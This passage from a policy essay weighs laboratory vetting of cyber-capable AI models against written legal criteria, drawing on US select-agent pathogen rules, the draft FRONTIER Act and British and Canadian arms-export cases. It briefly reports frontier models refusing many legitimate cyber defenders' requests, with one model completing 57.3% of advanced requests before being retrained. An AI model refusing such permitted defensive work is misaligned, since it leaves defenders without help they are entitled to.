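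Anthropic's June expansion reached organizations in a similar set of countries. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the Financial Times, describes them as friendly to the United States and lists fourteen, including France, India, Japan and Switzerland. Neither company explained in its announcement how it chose the countries. Deciding whether a country is friendly enough is a foreign policy judgment, and Anthropic made it after several weeks of talks with the US government, the security industry and its existing partners.

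Ten days after that expansion, Lutnick's letter cut off Anthropic's foreign partners, and OpenAI announced its own partnerships while Anthropic's partners still had no access. So although laboratories can quickly admit defenders in allied countries, they cannot promise that access will last. A French agency could gain access to one American company's cyber model in the same month that a French business lost access to another's, even if neither had done anything wrong.

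### The case for leaving it to the laboratories

A laboratory usually knows a new model before anyone else does, and it can adjust its access tiers to fit that model. OpenAI released four specialized cyber models in 2026, and its rules vary even among its general models. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from the newer GPT-6.2 Sol. A legislature could hardly keep up with such distinctions. But a laboratory can know its models better than outsiders do and still not understand them well. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) took an Anthropic risk report as a sign that the company finds its own models' capabilities and risks hard to understand.

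The laboratory also sees what users do after it approves them. An official who approves a hospital has only the application to judge by, whereas the company running the model may notice if the hospital's account starts probing a bank. The company can then cut off the account at once, because the model never left its servers. A mistaken approval does less harm if the company notices in time, so a laboratory can risk approving some applicants whom an official would have to refuse.

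How much a laboratory can see of its customers' activity depends on what data it keeps. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes how Anthropic made data retention compulsory when it launched Fable 5. Some OpenAI customers have "zero data retention", which limits what the company stores. Daybreak approval does not include this arrangement, and customers who use GPT-6 Cyber under it must set up a separate system for safety checks. OpenAI may also know little about a vendor's customers when the vendor builds the model into its own product.

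A laboratory can change a model's safeguards as well as the list of people allowed to use it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that frontier models were often refusing requests from many defenders. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber had completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in the company's test. Security researchers complained, and OpenAI trained its successor to refuse less. An official who controlled only the list could not have fixed the refusals. But the complaints came from people who wanted a more permissive model, and the potential victims of an attack have no similar way to press for a stricter one.

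Laboratories can also fund the users they approve. A water company with permission to use a model may still lack the budget or staff to do so. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to a program that offers such defenders subsidized access, training and technical help. A licensing agency could approve the same company but would need a separate budget to help it.

Amodei argues more broadly that responsible companies can start a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy their safety practices to attract staff and customers. The three access programs fit that account, since they all appeared within seven months and no law required them. They also fit a simpler explanation, that the companies had similar models and wanted to sell them to the same security teams.

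### The case against

When laboratories decide whom to trust, they are also choosing customers. Shao writes that OpenAI sees cybersecurity as an important way to increase business sales, and that Google and Anthropic are competing for the same buyers. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a laboratory chose a company for security or for sales, because the companies that matter most to everyone's security are often also the biggest customers. A bank may be on OpenAI's list because millions of people depend on it, or because it spends heavily on software.

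The choice also affects competition among the users. Singh warns in *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the 'AI Avengers'* that an exclusive group like Glasswing could break antitrust law, and calls for regulatory oversight to keep it from becoming a front for an illegal cartel. The warning is not evidence that the partners have colluded. But a small security vendor outside the group has to compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which got Mythos Preview at the start.

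A refused applicant usually has no right to an explanation. OpenAI's *Request access* tells institutions that want GPT-Rosalind only that they may be eligible later if OpenAI cannot admit them now. A university that gets this answer cannot tell whether it was refused for lack of places or because of doubts about its biosafety, which it could address.

A laboratory can also restrict people without telling them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5 with a policy that secretly limited the model's use for AI research. Researchers and developers objected within hours, and Anthropic had reversed the policy by the next day. Public pressure worked quickly here, but it can only work on restrictions that people find out about.

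Laboratories also lack classified intelligence. An identity check can confirm that a company exists and that its director is a real person, but it is unlikely to reveal that a foreign intelligence service secretly funds the company. A government may know this. US officials objected to some Mythos partners with close Chinese links, so they evidently judged those partners differently than Anthropic did, though it is unclear whether they relied on secret information. A laboratory can partly solve this problem by asking the government to check names, as long as the government's advice does not become a required approval.

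Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now each vet users separately for access to a strong model with fewer cyber safeguards. An impostor rejected by one company can apply to another, so unless the companies share information about refusals, protection is only as strong as the least careful company's vetting. Separate vetting also helps honest applicants, who may still get access elsewhere if one company wrongly refuses them.

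### Anthropic's November pause

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. According to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep pace with development. Amodei presented Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral.

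Anthropic had changed its mind about its filters before. On June 2, it wrote that no developer, to its knowledge, had safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level cyber capabilities. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public, confident that its new guardrails were sufficient. Those two judgments and the later decision to pause may all have been reasonable when Anthropic made them, since both filters and models changed in between. The pause is good evidence that a laboratory will sometimes give up sales for safety without a government order. But Anthropic still decides when its filters are good enough to start selling again.

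The pause makes vetting more important. A refused applicant can still use most of a new model when it goes on general sale with safeguards, but if new models go only to vetted organizations, that applicant has to use an older model or buy from a competitor. A pause on general release does not by itself stop Anthropic's own employees from using new models, and Glasswing's rules for outside partners do not cover such use. In August, Axios reported that employees were making heavy use of Mythos 5 and a model called Model 2, which the company had no plans to release.

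## What would written legal criteria say, and when are they worth writing?

Members of Glasswing, Daybreak and Fairwind got access under a company's policy, which the company can rewrite. Criteria in law would set conditions for access that neither a laboratory nor a minister could change overnight. Since 2003, the United States has set such conditions for access to dangerous germs and poisons, which scientists need for research and terrorists could use as weapons.

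### How the pathogen rules work

Congress ordered tighter controls on dangerous pathogens and toxins after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001. The Departments of Health and Human Services (HHS) and Agriculture run the resulting Federal Select Agent Program. They keep a list of "select agents and toxins", including the anthrax bacterium, the Ebola virus and ricin, and control who may possess, use or transfer them. HHS later sorted its list into tiers through a rule in the Federal Register, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), which set separate security requirements for Tier 1, the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse.

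An institution must register before it can hold any of them. *Registration and related security risk assessments*, in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, requires it to name a Responsible Official, who answers for its compliance. The government checks the institution, that official, and anyone who owns at least half of the institution or manages its work with the agents. Public agencies and public universities are exempt from the checks on the institution and its owners. A certificate covers one site and specific agents and activities, and lasts no more than three years.

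Each person who will handle the agents then needs approval too. The institution decides whether the person has a "legitimate need" for access, a condition that Congress set in the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*. The FBI carries out a "security risk assessment", which is only an electronic records check to find out whether the applicant is a "restricted person".

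Congress defined that term in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It covers:

- anyone under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, or with a conviction for one
- fugitives, unlawful drug users and foreigners who are in the country unlawfully
- anyone with a past commitment to a mental institution or a formal ruling of mental incapacity
- anyone with a dishonorable discharge from the armed forces
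- members and agents of terrorist organizations
- agents of governments that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, and those countries' nationals unless they are permanent US residents

Officials must refuse a restricted person access to select agents and toxins. Under the eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, they may also refuse someone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. They may refuse anyone if that is "necessary to protect public health and safety". The written criteria therefore let officials use their judgment to refuse other people, but not to admit a restricted person.

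Approval lasts at most three years. A person denied approval has 180 days to appeal in writing to the HHS Secretary, and an institution has 30, according to the eCFR's *Administrative review* (2012). The regulation sets no deadline for the Secretary's answer.

### What the program's record shows

At the end of 2024, 8,902 people at 230 institutions had approval, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report. During the year officials granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and refused 18 people as restricted persons, or about one refusal for every 234 approvals. The program refused 17 people in 2023. Of the 18 refused in 2024, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions and three were unlawful drug users. None was refused for links to terrorism. Four people appealed, and all lost.

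The refusal rate may be this low because dangerous people know the list and don't apply, expecting to fail, because employers weed them out earlier, or because the check misses them. The program received no reports of theft in 2024, which is mildly reassuring, but an inventory may not reveal that someone took a few cells and grew more. The figures are better evidence that almost all applicants can predict the answer from the criteria than that the check keeps dangerous people out.

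New institutions have a much harder time getting approved than individuals. Officials had 15 registration applications to consider in 2024, including 12 from earlier years. They approved seven, one of which dated from 2019. Applicants may have caused some of the delay themselves, since a laboratory has to pass an inspection before it can start work. But a hospital that waited even one year for a cyber model would probably lose its head start.

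### What a records check cannot find

Bruce Ivins was a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory in Fort Detrick, Maryland. The Justice Department concluded that he had mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. He killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

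The FBI's risk assessments did not exist in 2001, so they could not have stopped the letters. But Ivins went on working with anthrax for years after they began. He was an American citizen with a respected employer, an obvious need for the material and no criminal record. He had also been seeing psychiatrists, which does not make anyone a restricted person. If the Justice Department was right that he sent the letters, the government kept approving his access while it was looking for the sender.

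The criteria test a person's record, and Ivins's record was clean. They don't test what an applicant intends, and it is hard to see how a legislator could write a test of intent that a clerk could apply. Officials partly accepted this in 2012, and laboratories with Tier 1 agents must now assess whether employees are suitable before giving them access and keep assessing them afterward. These assessments involve colleagues and supervisors, who might notice threats or erratic behavior that no database records, but they also rely on the personal judgment that written criteria are supposed to limit.

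### Translating the rules to AI

Most of the pathogen rules have a plausible equivalent for AI models. The criteria in the middle column are illustrations, not an existing proposal.

| Pathogen rule | Possible criterion for AI access | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| List of agents, with a stricter Tier 1 | List of models or tested skills, with a stricter top tier | Partly: new models appear every few months |
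| Registered institution with a Responsible Official | Registered organization with an employee who answers for its users | Yes |
| Checks on owners and managers | The same checks, to find hidden foreign control | Partly: a 50% threshold misses smaller stakes |
| Legitimate need | Proof that the organization defends, builds or tests particular systems | Yes |
| Restricted persons | A bar on people with computer-crime convictions or ties to hostile governments | Partly: US records cover few foreign users |
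| Security, biosafety and incident plans | Secure accounts and a plan for stolen logins | Yes |
| Approval for one site, named agents and named activities | Approval for named accounts, models and target systems | Yes, apart from the site |
| Three-year limit | A limit of months, or until a much stronger model arrives | Yes, with a shorter term |
| Inspections and reports of loss | Checks of usage logs and reports of stolen accounts | Yes, and logs may reveal more |
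| Written appeal | Written appeal, with a deadline for the answer | Yes |
| Locks, containment and inventories | None for the user, because the model stays on the laboratory's servers | No counterpart |
| None | Consent from the owner of any system the user attacks | No counterpart: lawmakers would have to add it |

The most important gap is the missing rule on consent. A scientist who grows anthrax in a sealed room needs no one else's permission, but a penetration tester breaks into someone else's system. A statute could go further than Daybreak's ban on unauthorized testing and require testers to keep the owner's written consent, which an auditor could compare with the logs. This would catch some dishonest users who have clean records. It would be less effective against a user who has consent to attack one network and secretly uses the same exploit on another.

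Nationality rules also cause problems. The pathogen rules bar nationals of countries that sponsor terrorism, a list that has traditionally included Iran and North Korea but not China or Russia, the countries Lutnick named in his letter to Anthropic. Copying the list would miss the governments that US officials fear most in cyberspace, while adding countries to it would shut out many honest engineers. The foreign-agent test is better targeted, but the FBI is unlikely to have much on file about a security engineer in Seoul or Lyon, so allied governments would have to help with the checks.

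The number of applicants could reach the hundreds of thousands if Anthropic is right about demand. At the 2024 rate of 4,210 approvals a year, the pathogen program would take almost 24 years to approve 100,000 people. A simple records check could go much faster. Most of the restricted categories also appear in the federal law on who may buy a gun, and the FBI runs more than 20 million gun-related checks a year. But inspections would not scale. The pathogen program made 196 in 2024.

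### When a rule pays for itself

Legal scholars distinguish rules, whose content lawmakers settle in advance, from standards, which someone must work out when a case arises. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving unreasonably fast is a standard. The pathogen regulations contain both. The bar on people with serious convictions is a rule, while the power to refuse access when public safety requires it is a standard.

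The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that a rule usually takes more work to create than a standard, because lawmakers have to research the answer before they have seen a case. A standard usually takes more work to use, because each applicant has to guess what it means and each official has to investigate afresh. Rules are therefore worth writing when there are many similar cases. If cases are rare or very different, most of the research behind a rule goes unused.

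Rules can also change behavior more effectively, because people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. A water company that reads in a regulation that it needs secure logins and a named security officer can arrange both before it applies. If the company instead has to convince an official that it is trustworthy, it doesn't know what to prepare.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agency spends $2 million writing access criteria. Each application would cost $10,000 to decide without the criteria, because senior officials and their staff would have to judge it, but only $500 with them, because a junior employee could check the documents. The criteria would save $9,500 per application and pay for themselves after about 211 applications.

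On these figures, writing criteria just for OpenAI's 20 preview customers, or just for the 100 or so institutions in Lutnick's annex, would have cost more than it saved. Glasswing's 200 partners would almost have justified the expense, and Google's reported 650 would have repaid it three times over. Rejected applications also cost money to decide, so they would add to the savings. Case-by-case approval made some economic sense in June 2026, when the lists were short, but it makes much less for a program open to every hospital and utility in the country.

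The calculation leaves out mistakes, which could easily matter more than staff time. Suppose the junior employee's checklist lets through one more attacker in every 1,000 applicants than a careful official would, and each attack does $20 million of damage. The checklist then adds an expected $20,000 of harm per case, more than twice what it saves, so it never pays for itself. The result reverses if officials with thousands of files to review miss more attackers than the checklist does. Nobody has published data showing which is true for AI access.

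Kaplow separates when lawmakers decide from how much detail they include, so rules can be detailed. Access criteria could treat a bank, a volunteer software maintainer and a foreign ministry differently and still be rules, as long as the text set out the differences beforehand. More detail would reduce the number of bad results but make the criteria more expensive to write and harder for small organizations to follow.

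A standard can also become something like a rule as decisions accumulate, since each decision can guide the next. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats precedent as part of how legal commands evolve. But precedent only helps people who can read it, so a company that applied in the autumn could learn almost nothing from decisions that officials made in June but did not explain.

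### When models change faster than the rules

The 211 cases have to arrive before the rule is out of date. If the agency in the example had to rewrite the rule every six months at full cost, it would need 211 cases every six months. A new government can also end a rule early. The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation, within months of its publication.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues against legislating too soon. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might become dangerous but not exactly how. A law written then, he argues, might have imposed pointless duties and missed the worst risks. The company therefore supported transparency laws first, to gather evidence for stricter ones. By June 2026, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived and called for binding rules on the dangers already visible,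 though he still opposed legislating for dangers that were not yet visible.

This is a good argument against fixing technical thresholds in a statute. It is weaker against criteria for users, because the facts about users change more slowly. A new model may make last year's cyber test useless, but it doesn't change whether an applicant runs a hospital, who owns the hospital, or whether its security chief has a conviction for fraud. How strict the criteria should be does depend on the model, but lawmakers could leave that to a schedule that an agency updates. In the earlier example, an update that cost $200,000 would pay for itself after only 22 cases.

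The pathogen rules already work roughly like this. Congress last changed the categories of restricted persons in 2004, while officials review the list of agents every two years and have revised it several times, most recently in January 2025. AI models would need far more frequent reviews, but the division of labor is sensible.

A numbering mistake once left a gap in the law, though. In 2004 Congress tied the crime of possession by a restricted person to two numbered sections of the regulations. HHS then renumbered the regulations, which moved the list that included ricin to a different section. In 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a ricin charge because the statute still cited the old sections. Congress fixed this in 2019 by citing the whole part of the regulations instead. The gap had lasted about 14 years, in a field where the science was moving much more slowly than AI.

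### What Congress has in front of it

The main federal proposals are about developers and their models. One of them touches on users, but only in an emergency.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would govern whether a model can be released but not who can use it afterward. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of the most powerful models would have to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market.

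On June 2, 2026, the day Trump signed his executive order, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* ready. The draft ranged from cybersecurity to education and the workforce, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* described its requirements for frontier models as the most important part for many companies. Those requirements apply to developers, not their customers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet of significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups.

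Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the core of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to two House committees that day, and it was still pending in September. The bill covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and adds duties for bigger companies. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports among the duties, none of which determines who may use a model.

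The exception is section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could temporarily restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The order could apply to "particular persons or categories of persons" or to particular uses, so a secretary could cut off some customers but not others. The order would have to include the conditions for lifting it, which four House members asked Lutnick for in June.

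Section 8 gives the Secretary a way to exclude people in a crisis but no test for admitting them in normal times, so it would still not amount to access criteria. Only the developer has the right to a quick hearing and to apply for an end to the order. A hospital that lost access would have to rely on the laboratory to argue its case.

The bill would also make section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, describes this as an attempt by Congress to take back some control from the executive branch. But the provision might not prevent a repeat of June, because another secretary could cite foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did, and argue that the restriction had nothing to do with catastrophic risk as the bill defines it.

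The sponsors tried to keep the bill up to date by having the Commerce Department review the requirements for developers' risk frameworks every year and the coverage thresholds at least every two years. But the department could only raise those thresholds, and a change would take at least 180 days to come into force. As developers learn to get more from less computing power, a dangerous model could fall below the computing threshold, and officials could not lower the threshold to cover it. The Canary Institute wants officials to have that power.

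Amodei's proposals also leave out users. In June he wanted outside testers to examine models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed, with protections against political favoritism, but the plan didn't cover who gets access. None of the five principles in his November essay covers access either. Anthropic would remain free to choose Glasswing's members under both plans. But Amodei may simply consider release the more urgent problem.

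A state legislature might act before Congress does. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on developers' transparency, audits and incident reports, but it appears to leave states free to regulate the people who use AI systems.

The FRONTIER Act's rules for auditors are the closest thing to a licensing code for trusted users. The largest developers would have to hire federally licensed independent verification organizations. To get a license, applicants would submit their methods, their staff's qualifications and a plan for keeping up with new technology, and would have to prove their independence from the AI industry. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a license if an auditor lost that independence or its methods became obsolete. A version for defenders could require a genuine defensive role instead of independence, and account security instead of audit methods. The drafters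 would still have to define "adequate", the bill's word for an acceptable audit plan, so that a hospital could tell from the statute whether it qualified.

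## What do arms exports show about ministers who decide under written criteria?

A word like "adequate" leaves much of a decision to whoever applies it. Governments have long faced this problem with weapons. In Britain, Canada and most of the European Union, ministers or their officials decide, under published criteria, which arms can be exported and to whom. This arrangement falls between case-by-case approval and codified criteria, and opponents of particular sales have tested it in court.

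### Britain under the 1939 Act

Parliament passed the Import, Export and Customs Powers (Defence) Act at the start of the Second World War. Ministers could use it to ban or license the export of almost anything, and it set no criteria for their decisions. Labour and Conservative governments relied on it for decades after the war.

Ministers wrote guidelines for themselves. In 1985 the government told Parliament that it would not supply lethal equipment to Iran or Iraq, which were at war, and would refuse new orders for other defense equipment that would significantly prolong or worsen the fighting. According to Oxford University Press' *The Scott Report*, three junior ministers relaxed the policy toward Iraq after the war ended in 1988, without telling Parliament or the public. According to an account of their letters in *Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD)*, one of them, William Waldegrave,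 was content in February 1989 to apply "a more liberal policy" without announcing it. He later signed letters stating that the policy had not changed.

Customs officers found that the engineering company Matrix Churchill had exported to Iraq machine tools that could make military equipment, and three of its executives went on trial. The trial collapsed in 1992 after evidence emerged that ministers had known about the likely military use. The government then asked a senior judge, Sir Richard Scott, to investigate.

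In his February 1996 report, Scott found Waldegrave's letters "apt to mislead", according to a government briefing in *Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD)*, but accepted that Waldegrave had not thought of the new approach as a change in policy. In March the Deputy Prime Minister still told members of Parliament (MPs) that the guidelines "were not changed", according to the official record, Hansard (1996).

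The two sides could keep disagreeing because the guidelines had no legal force. Ministers had written them and could reword them in private letters, then deny that the policy had changed. The unpublished framework that the White House agreed with AI companies in August 2026 has a similar weakness, since outsiders would not know if officials changed it.

Scott also criticized governments of both parties for continuing to use wartime emergency powers, and Oxfam notes that he recommended a thorough review of the 1939 Act. Parliament took six years to pass a replacement.

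### The criteria and the people who apply them

The Export Control Act 2002 ties export controls to stated purposes, such as protecting national security and preventing breaches of human rights. It also requires the minister in charge to publish guidance on using the licensing power and to lay the guidance before Parliament. Anyone who uses the power must "have regard to" the guidance, a weaker duty than following it.

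Ministers can also rewrite the guidance. The UK Working Group on Arms objected that this gave ministers too much discretion and Parliament too small a role, according to the Quadripartite Committee's *First Report*.

The current guidance is the Strategic Export Licensing Criteria, which the trade secretary at the time, Anne-Marie Trevelyan, announced in December 2021. Trevelyan (2021), in *Trade Policy Update*, set out eight criteria:

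| Criterion | What it covers | What the government must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sanctions, treaties and other international obligations | Refuse if a license would be inconsistent with them |
| 2 | Human rights and the laws of war | Refuse if there is a clear risk of internal repression or a serious violation of the laws of war |
| 3 | Peace inside the buyer's country | Refuse if there is a clear risk that the export would, overall, undermine it |
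| 4 | Peace between countries | Refuse if there is a clear risk that the export would, overall, undermine it |
| 5 | The security of Britain and its allies | Take the risk into account |
| 6 | The buyer's conduct, including on terrorism | Refuse if there is a clear risk of terrorism or organized crime offenses; otherwise take the buyer's record into account |
| 7 | Diversion to the wrong user or use | Take the risk into account |
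| 8 | Harm to the buyer's economy | Take the risk into account |

Most of the mandatory refusals apply only if someone finds a "clear risk", so a minister who finds none is free to approve the export. Diversion is the closest equivalent to a thief stealing a hospital's login for a cyber model, but the risk of it never requires a refusal by itself.

Trevelyan kept other kinds of flexibility. The government would not apply the criteria "mechanistically" or refuse a license over a "purely theoretical risk". In exceptional cases it could refuse a license for reasons outside the criteria if the export might badly damage Britain's international relations. The criteria would also apply "without prejudice to" specific measures that ministers announced to Parliament, so a minister could in effect make an exception by announcing it there.

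In law, the business secretary decides whether to grant each license. But companies made 14,849 applications for standard individual licenses in 2025, according to the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026). That is almost 60 every working day, too many for a minister to study. Civil servants in the Export Control Joint Unit handle the applications, with advice from the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Defence and, for sensitive computer technology, the National Cyber Security Centre. If an adviser recommends refusal, the departments meet to discuss it. A refused exporter can appeal.

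The Export Control Joint Unit (2025) recorded 2,867 decisions on standard licenses in the first three months of 2025, with 95% approved and 5% refused. This volume suggests that if ministers had to approve AI users and thousands of organizations applied, officials would make nearly all the decisions and the minister would handle a few politically sensitive ones.

### Arms for Saudi Arabia

In March 2015 a coalition led by Saudi Arabia began bombing Houthi rebels in Yemen, partly with British-made aircraft and bombs. The Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), a British pressure group, went to court that December to stop the sales. It argued that Criterion 2 required the government to refuse licenses because repeated strikes on civilians showed a clear risk of serious violations of the laws of war. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2017.

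CAAT won its appeal in June 2019 on only one point. The government had kept a database of alleged violations but had not tried to determine whether the coalition had committed any. The Court of Appeal's *The Queen (on the application of Campaign Against the Arms Trade)* (2019) explains that ministers could not rationally judge the future risk without first assessing past incidents where possible. The judges expressed no view on whether Britain should sell arms to Saudi Arabia. Etherton, Irwin and Singh (2019), in *Campaign Against Arms Trade, R (On the Application Of)*, called irrationality "a deliberately high threshold". A claimant has to show that the process was not reasonably open to the minister, and it isn't enough that the judges would have preferred another one.

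The ruling did not suspend existing licenses, and CAAT had not asked for that. But the government had to make its decisions again, and according to CAAT's *Saudi Arabia*, it could not issue new licenses for arms that might be used in Yemen until it had done so. In September 2019 the trade secretary, Liz Truss, apologized to the court because her department had issued two licenses that breached the government's undertaking.

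Officials then adopted a new method. They asked whether a breach of the laws of war was possible or unlikely in each alleged strike that had probably happened and involved a fixed-wing aircraft. They treated every "possible" breach as a real one when assessing future risk. In July 2020 Truss told Parliament that the incidents were isolated and had occurred at different times and for different reasons. She concluded that there was no clear risk, and licensing resumed.

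CAAT sued again and lost in June 2023. In *Campaign Against Arms Trade v SSIT*, Popplewell and Henshaw (2023) reviewed eight incidents that CAAT emphasized, including an air strike on a bus in a market that reportedly killed about 43 people. They found nothing irrational in how officials had classified the incidents. Much of the evidence was secret, so security-cleared lawyers argued on CAAT's behalf in closed hearings, and the judges gave some of their reasons only in a closed judgment.

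In the 2023 judgment, the court also confirmed that ministers may not weigh political considerations in the clear-risk test. A minister who finds a clear risk cannot set aside Criterion 2 because the buyer is a valuable ally. This limit is weaker in practice, because the minister has to predict how a friendly government will behave. Judges defer heavily to ministers on such predictions because the courts lack the government's diplomatic and military expertise.

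The litigation improved the process and interrupted new licenses for about a year, but it did not change the decision. The government said in *Notices to exporters 2023/10* (2023) that it would keep using the revised method even though it had won. Reaching the same decision by a better method is not a failure if the decision was right, but CAAT could not check whether it was, because the list of possible breaches was secret.

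### F-35 parts for Israel

In the Saudi case, the government argued that the exports met the criteria. A year after the 2023 judgment, ministers agreed in another case that some exports failed to meet them.

British officials began reviewing arms licenses for Israel two days after Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023. They judged in June 2024 that Israel was committed to following the laws of war in Gaza, and in July that it was not. Their main reasons were its treatment of detainees and the effect of the war on civilians. Britain had changed government in July, but nobody challenged the officials' good faith in court.

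The foreign secretary, David Lammy, advised that there was a clear risk of serious violations and called this "the only conclusion available to him". On September 2 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, suspended about 30 of roughly 350 licenses but exempted parts for the F-35, an American-led combat aircraft. British companies supply many of its critical components, some of which go into a shared pool of spares that Israel can use.

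The defense secretary advised that Britain could not withhold parts from Israel without disrupting every country's F-35s, which would have a "profound impact on international peace and security". The exception covered the spares pool, where officials generally could not tell who would use a part, but in principle it did not cover parts they could identify as going to Israel.

Officials told Reynolds that he could apply the criteria to the F-35 parts or depart from them. They reminded him of Trevelyan's clause about specific measures. He chose to depart from the criteria and informed Parliament the same day.

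Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organization, challenged the exception. In *The King (on the application of Al-Haq)*, Males and Steyn (2025) refused Al-Haq permission to bring the case in June 2025. They held that a court could check an export decision against the criteria only if the minister had claimed to apply them, and Reynolds had not. They also declined to rule on whether the exports broke treaties that Parliament had not made part of British law. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in November. In *Al-Haq, R (on the application of) v Secretary Of State*, Dingemans (2025) agreed that Reynolds had disapplied the policy, as the 2021 announcement allowed, so Al-Haq could not rely on it to argue about international law.

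Ministers thus ran less legal risk if they openly set the criteria aside than if they applied them badly. GLAN's *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports*, written from the campaigners' side, calls the result an "accountability gap". That describes the courts' role fairly, but Parliament could still question Reynolds. Unlike the ministers of 1989, he had to admit that he was making an exception and explain why. He had more to explain because there was a published test and officials had found that the exports failed it.

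The criteria also restricted other exports. By September 2026 the government had suspended or refused more than 80 licenses for equipment that Israel could use in Gaza, according to *UK almost triples its block on arms export licences to Israel* (Prinsley, 2026). F-35 parts remained largely exempt, according to *UK nearly triples blocked arms export licences to Israel as policy tightens* (Eichner, 2026).

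Reynolds could not separate Israel from other F-35 users, and he kept supplying them all. Anthropic had a similar problem in June 2026, when it could not separate foreign users from American ones, and it switched off two models for everyone. If an AI model were part of a security product that thousands of companies shared, criteria for individual users would not settle whether to keep supplying everyone or cut everyone off.

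### Canada before and after 2019

Canada's sale of armored vehicles to Saudi Arabia is a useful comparison because Canada changed its law during the sale. In 2014, a Canadian subsidiary of General Dynamics agreed to supply the vehicles for about 15 billion Canadian dollars. The Export and Import Permits Act then provided that the foreign minister "may" issue permits, but it did not specify when he had to refuse them. A 1986 cabinet policy called for tight control of exports to governments that persistently abused human rights, unless there was no reasonable risk that they would use the goods against civilians.

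The foreign minister, Stéphane Dion, approved permits for most of the deal in April 2016. Daniel Turp, a Montreal law professor, asked the Federal Court to cancel them. The court dismissed his case in *Turp v. Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2017). It held that Dion had wide discretion, that he had considered the relevant factors, including human rights, and that judges could not reweigh them. The cabinet policy guided Dion but did not bind him. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2018.

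Parliament then amended the Act so that Canada could join the Arms Trade Treaty, and the changes took effect in September 2019. The minister must now consider whether an export could undermine peace or contribute to harms such as serious violations of the laws of war, terrorism or serious violence against women and children. The minister must refuse the permit if a "substantial risk" of any of the listed harms remains after measures to reduce it. This duty is stronger than the British duty to have regard to guidance, because a Canadian minister can't make an exception by announcing one to Parliament.

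The Saudi sale passed the new test. Before the amendments took effect, Canada had stopped approving new permits for Saudi Arabia after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. Officials reviewed the exports and found no substantial risk. In April 2020 the foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, announced the end of the freeze and said Canada had renegotiated parts of the contract. Canada therefore approved permits for the same vehicles and buyer both under the old law, which let the minister refuse, and under the new one, which required him to refuse if he found a substantial risk.

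Canada acted more firmly against Turkey. In April 2021 it canceled 29 permits after finding that Azerbaijan had used Canadian sensors on Turkish drones in its war with Armenia. But the government's reason was largely that Turkey had broken its assurances about how it would use the equipment, which could have justified cancellation under the old law too. It is hard to find a major Canadian decision that the amendments clearly changed.

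The minister also does not apply the new test to most military exports to the United States, because they do not need an individual permit. Canadian parts can therefore end up in American weapons, including F-35s, that the United States later sells to other countries.

### One European text, several answers

Britain's Criterion 2 came from the EU's Common Position 2008/944, which the member states adopted in December 2008. They agreed to refuse a license if there was a clear risk that a buyer might use the equipment in serious violations of the laws of war. They could consider their own economic interests, but these were not to affect how they applied the criteria.

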